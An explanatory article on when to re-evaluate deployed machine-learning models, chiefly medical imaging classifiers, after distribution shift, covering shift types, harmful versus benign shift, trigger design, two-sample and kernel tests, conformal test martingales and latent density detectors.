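# When to re-evaluate a deployed AI model after its data has changed

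## What distribution shift is and what a re-evaluation trigger does

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data that the model receives in use. Hospitals, banks and transport companies keep models running for years after the original test, while their patients, customers, equipment and working habits change. A re-evaluation trigger is a rule for when somebody has to test the model again. Regulators have written several kinds of trigger into law and statisticians have proposed others, but they disagree about what should prompt a new test.

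A change of scanner can make an X-ray classifier perform worse or better. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, then tested them on X-rays from another's. They matched the new test images to the original test set by pneumonia rate and age mix, so the scanner was the main difference. Average precision (a score for how well a model ranks true cases above the rest) dropped substantially when classifiers trained on IDC images were tested on Philips images, but rose when classifiers trained on Philips images were tested on IDC images.

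### Covariate, label and concept shift

X is the input, here an image, and Y is the outcome, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. Their joint distribution can be written as a product in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X) = P(Y)·P(X|Y). The usual name for a shift depends on which factor has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly, as a change in P(X) while the relation P(Y|X) stays the same. The scanner swap comes close to this, as does a case in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. In that case, a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and the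 recall rate of a breast-screening AI tripled although the AI itself had not changed.

In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of changing scanners from that of other differences between hospitals. They trained a network on 300 images from Fujifilm machines at one Spanish hospital to tell Covid-19 patients from healthy controls. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). At a second hospital with the same Fujifilm device, the AUC fell by 0.098. On Carestream images from that hospital it fell by 0.189, and on General Electric images by 0.335, which made the network no better than chance. The General Electric device converts X-ray exposure into pixel values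 linearly, while the other two do so logarithmically. Each test set had only 94 images, so these drops are rough estimates.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y), while the cases of each outcome look the same as before. Flu season is the standard example. Rates can differ much more between hospital systems. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A network could exploit this difference, because the networks in the study recognised the hospital system behind more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

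Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(Y|X). When a medical body revises the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, the same laboratory result can lead to a different diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the most severe form of shift. It is also the hardest to detect, since the inputs may look the same as before.

Real changes often mix all three. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) points out that an epidemic changes how many people have a disease, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Terminology also varies. Many authors write "drift" where others write "shift", and Rotalinti and colleagues call label shift "target drift".

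### Harmful and benign shift

Knowing which factor moved does not settle whether anyone should worry. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore sort shifts by their effect. Let R_S be the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, on the source data (the kind it was built on), and R_T its risk on the target data (the kind it now receives). A shift is harmful if

R_T > R_S + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that somebody fixes in advance, and benign otherwise. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a model whose error rate goes from 10% to 14% has undergone a benign shift, and one that reaches 16% a harmful one.

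The same shift can be close to benign or disastrous, depending on which loss goes into the formula. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's AUC, averaged over eight findings, fell from 0.857 to 0.824, which many people would tolerate. But a model in use has to flag patients as well as rank them, and it flags a finding only when the score passes a cut-off. With the cut-offs from NIH data, the same network's sensitivity for oedema (the share of true cases it flagged) fell from 0.424 to 0.008. It still ranked oedema patients reasonably well, but nearly all their scores were now below the cut-off. In Hanoi, the average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably in part because the Vietnamese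 labels were cleaner, which would raise the measured AUC even if the network performed no better.

### Why a test result holds only for similar data

A test score is an average over a sample. If the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the average approaches the true risk as the sample grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, implies that about 3,750 test cases are enough for 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most two percentage points above the measured one. A larger test set narrows that margin for the source distribution but does not bound the error rate on a different distribution.

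Formal guarantees also apply only to the distribution used to certify them. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, and certifies how often those answers are right. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of an out-of-date policy fell to 0.753. Correcting for the new mix brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

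A model can perform much worse in deployment than in testing, even when the test looks careful. Developers commonly test a model on a random part of the collected data, which ensures that the test data resembles the training data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compared this practice with tests on devices, people and periods that the models had not seen, including nearly three years of data from underground mines. The random split overstated performance in deployment by up to 0.41, and the model that ranked best on it was not reliably the best in deployment.

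### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger specifies what someone observes, what threshold counts, who must act, and what they must do. Without the last two, people can see that the threshold has been crossed, but nobody is required to respond. For instance, a hospital and a supplier might agree that the supplier must retest the model on local images within 30 days if its sensitivity for oedema over the last 200 confirmed cases falls more than 0.05 below the documented figure.

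Rotalinti and colleagues describe two thresholds, one for a warning and a higher one for action. They also note that emerging guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring, while regulators mostly check that it takes place. The firm that has to notice when a new test is needed is therefore often the firm that would pay for it. Yet Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

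A trigger may require a re-evaluation or a re-certification. Re-evaluation means testing a deployed model again, which the maker, the user or an outside body can do. Re-certification is a new decision by a regulator or accredited body that the product may stay in use. A radiology department that runs its software on a set of local cases after buying a new scanner has re-evaluated it, but the product's legal status has not changed. A bad result may require a much smaller step than re-certification. After their Stanford results, Chapagai and colleagues recommend re-tuning the cut-offs on a local sample before use.

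An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that something is wrong. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats data monitoring as a trigger for reassessment, never as proof that the original guarantees still hold, because detectors raise false alarms and miss subtle changes.

### How triggers go wrong

Three measures describe how well a trigger works. The false alarm rate is the probability that it fires when no event it is meant to catch has happened, and the detection rate is the probability that it fires when one has. The detection delay is the time, or number of cases, between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm.

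| What has happened | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | Detection, after some delay | Miss |
| Benign shift | False alarm if the aim is to catch harm; detection if the aim is to catch any change | Correct if the aim is to catch harm; miss if the aim is to catch any change |
| No shift | False alarm | Correct |

The middle row causes much of the disagreement in this field, since two people can watch the same alarm and score it differently.

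A trigger with good detection and false alarm rates can still produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a maker monitors a model at 200 hospitals and a harmful shift begins at ten of them. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the trigger fires correctly at eight hospitals and wrongly at nine or ten. Repeating a check also raises the chance of a false alarm. A check with a 5% false alarm rate, run monthly on independent data, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with a sequential test, which users can consult after every new case while the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed level.

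A detection rate is also meaningful only with a time limit. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected a small concept shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. By the 2,000th probe, the system had already served the affected users.

### Labels that come late or never

Measuring a loss of performance requires knowing the right answers, which often take a long time to arrive in deployment. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three commercial examples. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, a streaming service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a loan defaults months after the lending decision. In medicine, the wait ranges from hours to months, according to *Validation is not enough*. If outcomes take six months to arrive, a trigger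 that relies on them cannot fire before then.

Some labels never become available, such as whether an applicant a bank rejected would have repaid. In hospitals, acting on a model's alerts can change the outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose an early-warning system correctly flags 50 patients who are about to deteriorate, and prompt treatment saves 30 of them. The records will show 20 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so a naive audit would underrate the system. In simulations of this effect, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* found severe bias in the observed performance figures, and recovered the true ones by modelling separately how the alerts changed treatment and how treatment changed outcomes.

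### Rival answers

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked in question 4a of its *Request for Public Comment* (2025) on AI-enabled medical devices, "What triggers the need for additional assessments and more intensive evaluation?" The agency said the document was for discussion and was neither draft nor final guidance. The replies and the research literature contain at least five different answers.

One approach is to act on any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a proposal by Vovk and colleagues to retrain a model as soon as incoming cases stop looking like independent draws from one distribution. Such a trigger needs no labels and can fire within days. But benign shifts also set it off, and Leest and colleagues report that the usual measures of change in the inputs correlate only weakly with loss of performance. They give the example of a streaming service whose records show customers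 listening less. Customers may be losing interest and about to leave in greater numbers, or a faulty database join may have filled their activity counts with zeros, which doesn't make them more likely to leave.

Podkopaev and Ramdas would rather wait for evidence that performance has dropped by more than the tolerance. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) similarly suggested to the FDA acting when a measure lies several standard deviations from its historical mean, or when many consecutive readings fall on the same side of it, as in factory quality control. This approach directly measures what users care about, but it has every problem that comes with relying on labels.

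A change to the product is much easier to establish because somebody made it on a known date. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2025) listed "all model updates" among its seven triggers, and *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing the performance claim after any retraining, new threshold or altered input mapping. It is harder to decide what counts as part of the product. A rule about the AI software alone would have missed the mammography update. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2025) therefore included new hardware, software and imaging protocols that feed the model, along with changes in the patient population.

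Reported harm is the oldest kind of trigger. The family physicians' list includes adverse events, near misses, hazard reports from clinicians and complaints from patients. Such reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. But they may come only after someone has been hurt, and they trigger a re-evaluation only if someone connects the injury with the model. People may not make that connection when the model missed a finding that a human might also have missed.

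The last type of trigger is a fixed schedule. The RSNA described human reviews once a year to detect drift, with monthly benchmarks in between and further checks after upgrades. A scheduled review doesn't depend on a drift detector, but a harmful shift that begins the day after an annual review can continue for a year if nothing else catches it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares intervening on a fixed schedule with never intervening and with intervening only when there are signs of drift and failing reliability. Its rationale is that a moderate shift may require only recalibrating the model's probabilities.

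Several proposals combine these answers. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data and, if there is one, testing whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance. *Validation is not enough* proposes using signals that need no labels as an early warning, then using outcomes to confirm it. Both approaches work only if harmful shifts show up in the early signals, and a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged may not.

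## The case for acting on any change in the data

Unlike most labels, a model's inputs are available immediately. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) argue in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that monitoring inputs therefore gives an early warning, which can prompt human review, further data collection or retraining.

Another reason to act on any change is that the original test result holds only for similar data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that, without further assumptions, a shift can degrade performance by any amount. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients in the data had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. The model hasn't changed, so its inputs must have, and nobody knows whether it is still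 accurate until the diagnoses come back. On this argument, the August test no longer gives grounds for trusting the model, and that is reason enough to act at once, whether or not the model has become worse.

### How a two-sample test works on images

Suppose a hospital keeps 1,000 X-rays from the model's original evaluation and compares them with the latest 1,000. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution, and rejects it if the sets differ by more than chance would explain. The hospital chooses the false alarm rate, often 5%. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, then depends on the size of the change and the number of cases.

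Such tests work well when each case is a single number, such as a patient's age. But even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and many tests lose power as that count grows. Analysts therefore first reduce each input to a short list of numbers. One method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the reference data vary most. Another uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers, its latent representation, and reconstructs the input from them. Any such reduction gives many different inputs the same short list, so it can hide a real change. Rabanser and colleagues thought this very unlikely unless someone designs the change to escape detection.

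The next step is to compute a statistic that measures how far apart the two sets are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number at a time. For every value z, the analyst finds the share of reference cases at or below z, F_p(z), and the same share among the new cases, F_q(z). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

If each case has 32 numbers, the analyst runs 32 tests. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, one or two would give a false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 32, so the analyst raises an alarm only if at least one test gives a p-value below 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed.

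Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers go together. If older patients' X-rays used to be brighter than average and are now darker, age and brightness may each have the same distribution as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It uses a kernel, a function k(a,b) that measures how similar two cases are. Rabanser and colleagues used k(a,b) = exp(−‖a−b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, and set σ to the median distance between cases. For m reference cases x and n new cases y, the estimate is

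MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(x_i, y_j),

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a case with itself. They give the average similarity within each set, and the last term subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the distributions are the same, the terms nearly cancel. If they differ, cases tend to resemble their own set more, and the result is positive. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) describes this geometrically: the kernel turns each distribution into a point in an abstract space, and MMD is the distance between the two points.

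The last step is to decide how large a value would be surprising. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The analyst pools the two sets, shuffles the cases, splits them in two again, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. Any difference between the shuffled sets is due to chance, so for a 5% false alarm rate the threshold is the value that 95% of the shuffles stay below. According to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024), this keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size. The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Ten X-rays of one patient, all in the new set, would break this condition.

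Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier instead of choosing a kernel. They label the reference cases 0 and the new cases 1, mix them, train the classifier on one part to tell the labels apart, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so with 400 held-out cases, an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. Their formula for power gives a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% a 64% chance of reaching significance with 400 held-out cases and a 94% chance with 1,000. The cases that the classifier most confidently labels as new can help an investigator see what has changed. However, the cases used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it.

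Lipton and colleagues use the deployed model itself as the classifier. Their method, black box shift detection, compares the model's predictions on reference data with its predictions on new inputs. Under label shift, sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, so the model flags the same share of each group. Suppose it flags 80% of pneumonia patients and 5% of the others. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 12.5% of all patients. If it later flags 20%, then 20% of patients must now have pneumonia, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.2.

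Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of a model's predictions changes if and only if the proportions of the true classes change. The proof requires that the training data include every class and that the model's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for each true class, be invertible. It does not cover a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look different, because label shift assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

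### An early comparison of the tests

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating images, making tiny edits designed to fool a network, removing one class, and combining these changes. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected, and ran each statistical test on 10 to 10,000 images at a 5% significance level. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

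| Data compared | Test | 10 pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, corrected | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Classifier's class probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, corrected | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Latent representations from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
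| Reference and new pictures | Classifier trained to separate them | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The best method overall ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the probabilities that an ordinary classifier assigned to each class. The theory behind this method covers only label shift, but it also worked well on other kinds of change. Anyone who has a classifier can therefore use it to detect shifts with little extra work.

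The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 100 pictures, this method detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. When only a tenth of the pictures had changed, it needed 1,000 pictures to detect 54% of shifts. Removing some or all of the zeros was a label shift, yet the method detected it only 7% of the time with 100 pictures and 70% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one batch at a time and left streaming data, where neighbouring cases are often alike, to future work.

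### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Weekly tests raise more false alarms than the monthly checks described earlier. At a 5% false alarm rate, they produce an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

A hospital could use the Bonferroni correction again and divide the 5% by 52, but that covers only one year. If monitoring has no end date, each test must receive a smaller share than the last so that the total never exceeds 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas examine a rule that gives the i-th test 6/(π²i²) of the 5%. By the 52nd week, the p-value must be below about 0.00001 to trigger an alarm, so the test would detect only very clear changes. Successive tests may also reuse the same data, and the correction doesn't account for this overlap. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations,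 the corrected bounds were looser than bounds designed for continuous checking.

### Betting against unchanged data

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate tests with a running bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, case by case, that the data have changed. If the data haven't changed, the odds are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence of a change. Mathematicians call the capital in a fair game a martingale, and this procedure is called a conformal test martingale.

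The procedure first scores how unusual each new case is. The score can be the model's prediction error, which requires a label. It can also be computed from the input alone, either as the distance to the nearest training case or as how improbable the input is under a density fitted to the training data.

The next step is to rank the new score among all the scores so far. The conformal p-value, p, is the share of scores lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

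The gambler then multiplies the capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is 1 for a bet on high ranks, −1 for a bet on low ranks, and 0 for no bet. The gambler has to choose ε before the case arrives. For a uniform p the factor averages 1, which makes the bet fair. Suppose a new scanner makes every image more distant from the training data than 95% of earlier images were. A gambler who bets on high ranks multiplies the capital by 1.45 each time, and 13 such images take it from 1 to more than 100. Since nobody knows the direction of a shift in advance, Vovk and colleagues spread the capital over all three bets and keep moving a little of it between them.

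Ville's inequality (1939) states that the capital in such a game has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. An alarm that goes off when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often anyone checks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the same bound for a broad family of bets, which may differ from one case to the next.

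Vovk and colleagues tried the method on models trained to predict the quality of white wines and then given red ones. The distance score, which uses only the inputs and not the labels, was the fastest. With the alarm threshold set at 100, it needed a median of 29 red wines, while scores based on prediction errors needed between 55 and 720, depending on the model and the score. However, red and white wines differ chemically far more than patients usually do from one month to the next.

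The gambler slowly loses money while the data stay the same. In simulations with a million unchanged cases, the median capital fell to 10^−1720, and after a later shift the gambler would have to win back these losses. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures, which measure how far the capital has risen from its earlier values. These react faster to late shifts but have a weaker guarantee. They will eventually raise a false alarm, though the average time until one is at least a chosen number of cases.

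The martingales can also miss a shift because each new case joins the pool used to rank later ones. After a shift, the pool fills with changed cases, and further changed cases begin to look normal. If the shift came before monitoring started, the whole stream may look normal. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the martingales failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case.

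The remedy is to compare every new case with a fixed reference set. But if that set happens to be unrepresentative, the gambler could profit even though nothing has changed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) solves this by calculating the exact probability of each possible next rank, given the earlier ones, and using those probabilities to set the odds.

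Liu and colleagues build on an earlier method that deducts a small amount from every bet to allow for error in the reference set. To avoid losses before the shift, they divide the starting capital among many gamblers who begin betting at different times. They tested this on ImageNet photographs using only a classifier's uncertainty about each picture, which requires no labels. With 1,000 reference pictures, and after 8,000 clean ones had passed, their method raised the alarm after a median of 51 corrupted pictures, compared with 245 for the earlier method. They also prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm has a fixed limit, any method's delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift.

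### A test that tolerates mild shifts

All of these tests can fire when the inputs change in a way that the model handles well. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more of the patients are young adults, the model's task becomes easier, because the training data include many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. But an influx of patients much older than those in the training data could be dangerous.

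Their method runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the method trains a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become:

w(x) = g(x)/f(x),

where f is the old density of the inputs and g the new one. The main martingale uses prediction errors. From this point on, it weights the earlier cases by w(x) before ranking a new one, so if young adults have become twice as common, each earlier young adult counts double. The gambler now bets against a more forgiving hypothesis, that the inputs have changed as estimated while outcomes still depend on them as before.

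The main martingale then raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed (a concept shift), or if the new inputs differ too much from the old ones for reweighting to work. If it is the only martingale to raise an alarm, that suggests a concept shift. The first four versions of the paper omitted a necessary condition from the theorem behind the false alarm guarantee. The fifth added the condition, which holds in the use described here.

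Prinster and colleagues tested the method on data from a US survey of medical spending, where they created a shift that made the model's prediction intervals contain the true value more often than before. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one didn't. Slightly brightening fewer than half of the pictures in CIFAR-10 also set off the standard martingale but not the weighted one. The weighted martingale did raise an alarm when they severely brightened 70% of the pictures.

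The method also detected real problems quickly. After a concept shift in the spending data, it took 116 cases on average to raise an alarm. A test from Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the intervals miss the true value took 537. But the main martingale needs labels, so the method loses some of the speed that makes monitoring inputs attractive.

### Benign shifts and what an alarm should require

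The main objection to acting on any change is that many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model much more expensive to run. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other side. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a harmless shift (p = 2.7 × 10^−10) between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

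More data makes this problem worse because a large enough sample reveals even a trivial difference. If a classifier can tell new cases from old ones only 51% of the time, a test with 40,000 held-out cases would still detect the difference 99% of the time, by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. The busiest hospitals would therefore receive the most alarms about unimportant changes.

Basing the score on prediction errors only partly solves the problem. Vovk and colleagues found that the martingale grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most after the switch to red wine. But in simulations of gradual drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the martingales behaved much the same whether the drift was harmful or benign.

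These results are a strong argument against Vovk and colleagues' proposal to retrain a model after every alarm. They are a weaker argument against alarms that only require somebody to investigate, because a benign shift then leads to nothing more than an investigation. Rabanser and colleagues tried an investigation that required little labeling. They took the cases that a classifier most confidently identified as new, obtained the correct labels, and checked the deployed model's answers. This distinguished harmful shifts from benign ones in their experiments, and they needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were cases in the sample to get a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

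Re-evaluating a model after any change in its data works better when someone can supply labels on request. A radiologist can read fifty recent X-rays soon after an alarm, but a bank can't quickly find out whether its newest borrowers will repay.

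## Latent density tests

A latent density test can score a single input as soon as it arrives, whereas a two-sample test compares two sets of inputs. It takes the network's latent representation of the input, often a list of several hundred numbers, and measures how improbable that list is under a density fitted to the training data. A hospital could use the score to send one odd X-ray to a radiologist, or average the scores over a month of X-rays to decide whether to re-evaluate the model. Researchers usually call the single-input version out-of-distribution detection.

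### From training data to an alarm

The analyst first passes each training input x_i through the trained network f and records the output of a late layer, usually the last one before classification, as the representation z_i = f(x_i).

The next step is to fit a density to these representations. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, describe a popular choice, which is one Gaussian distribution per class. The centre of class k is the mean of its N_k training representations,

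μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ z_i (over the inputs of class k),

and all classes share one covariance matrix C, which records how representations vary around their class means:

C = (1/N) Σ_k Σ (z_i − μ_k)(z_i − μ_k)ᵀ.

In d dimensions, the density of class k at a point z is then

p_k(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) |C|^(−1/2) exp(−½ MD_k(z)), where MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

MD_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class k. It measures the input's deviation relative to the class's usual variation in that direction, and a greater distance means a lower density. A new input's score is its smallest MD_k over all classes, so it counts as unusual only if it lies far from every class.

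The analyst sets the threshold on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to train the network or fit the density. For a 5% false alarm rate on single inputs, the threshold is the score that 95% of held-out inputs stay below. For batches, the analyst draws many batches from the held-out data, each the same size as the batches to be tested, and finds the value that 95% of their average scores stay below. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) sets its batch thresholds by this kind of resampling.

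### An example with 512 dimensions

Suppose the representations have 512 dimensions and follow a single Gaussian distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input from that distribution is then a sum of 512 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √1,024 = 32. The mean over a batch of 100 independent inputs has a standard deviation of 32/√100 = 3.2. For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is about 565 for a single input and about 517 for the batch mean.

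Suppose a new scanner doubles the variance in ten of the 512 dimensions. The average squared distance rises by ten, to 522. About one new image in ten exceeds 565, compared with one in twenty before, so the single-input test barely detects the change. The batch mean exceeds 517 about 92% of the time. Averaging makes a small, widespread change visible, although it can hide a few very unusual inputs among many ordinary ones.

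The example also shows why the threshold has to come from held-out data. An analyst has to estimate the true mean and covariance. If the estimates come from 10,000 training inputs, those inputs still average exactly 512, but new inputs from the same source average about 540, because the estimated covariance fits the training inputs slightly too well. A batch threshold of 517 would therefore set off an alarm on practically every batch, even though the data hadn't changed.

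### Relative distances, neighbours and flows

In the scanner example, 502 of the 512 dimensions add only noise to the score. A test on the ten affected dimensions alone would flag about half of the new images, but nobody knows in advance which ten those will be. Real changes can be just as concentrated. *NEO* (2025) reports that when image contrast changed, the dimension that moved most came from the same group of fewer than 20, out of 768, for 95% of the images.

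Ren and colleagues found the same problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. They gave it unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-10. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions in which the representations vary most, but looked alike in all the others, which swamped the difference. Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance,

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z),

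where MD_0 is the squared distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class. A direction that doesn't help to tell classes apart contributes about equally to both terms and cancels out. The AUC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones rose from 0.75 to 0.81. In a simulation where only one dimension carried any information, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

The ordinary distance can also become less useful as the model improves. In a network that classified bacterial DNA, the distance's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance did not have this problem. A supplier that retrains a model should therefore recheck both the model and the monitor.

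A Gaussian describes the data poorly if the representations form irregular clusters, but nearest-neighbour methods assume no particular shape. The simplest score is the distance from a new representation to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training representations, which is large where training data are sparse. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) tests a neighbourhood score on pretrained networks, using neighbourhoods of 1 to 100 examples. Such methods need the training representations for as long as monitoring lasts, while a Gaussian score needs only the means and the covariance matrix. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, warn that indefinite access to sensitive training data might violate privacy rules.

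Another alternative is a normalising flow, a neural network g that transforms complicated data into simple, usually Gaussian, data and can be run backwards. It gives the density

p(z) = p_G(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|,

where p_G is the Gaussian density and the determinant measures how much g stretches the space around z. Ren and colleagues fitted flows to the latent representations in their CIFAR experiment. The AUC was 0.76 for the flow's density and 0.78 for a relative version, compared with 0.75 and 0.81 for the Gaussians. The more flexible density gained little or nothing.

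### Embeddings from foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained by somebody else on broad data, and use its embeddings unchanged. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the Mahalanobis distance worked well with some image models and badly with others. They attribute this to the lengths of the embedding vectors, which vary much more than the Gaussian model allows. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved detection across 44 models. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this version also has no settings to tune.

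*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small autoencoder on a medical foundation model's embeddings of ordinary images, then measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the embedding of a new one. The reconstruction error is a vector. Earlier methods used only its length, which treats errors in all directions alike. *MaRS* uses its Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to errors in directions where the autoencoder is normally accurate. This score outperformed established ones on three types of medical imaging, and it requires no labels and no change to the foundation model.

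Embeddings also work with the batch and sequential tests described earlier. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) trains a classifier to tell old driving scenarios from new ones by their latent representations. If it finds a moderate shift, it examines the nearest neighbours of each scenario to locate the change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses embeddings to place bets against unchanged data. After t inputs, it looks for the starting point τ of a possible shift that maximises

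[(τ − 1)(t − τ + 1)/t] · ‖mean embedding before τ − mean embedding from τ on‖².

It then trains a simple classifier to separate the two parts of the stream. This suits cases where nobody knows what kind of shift to expect.

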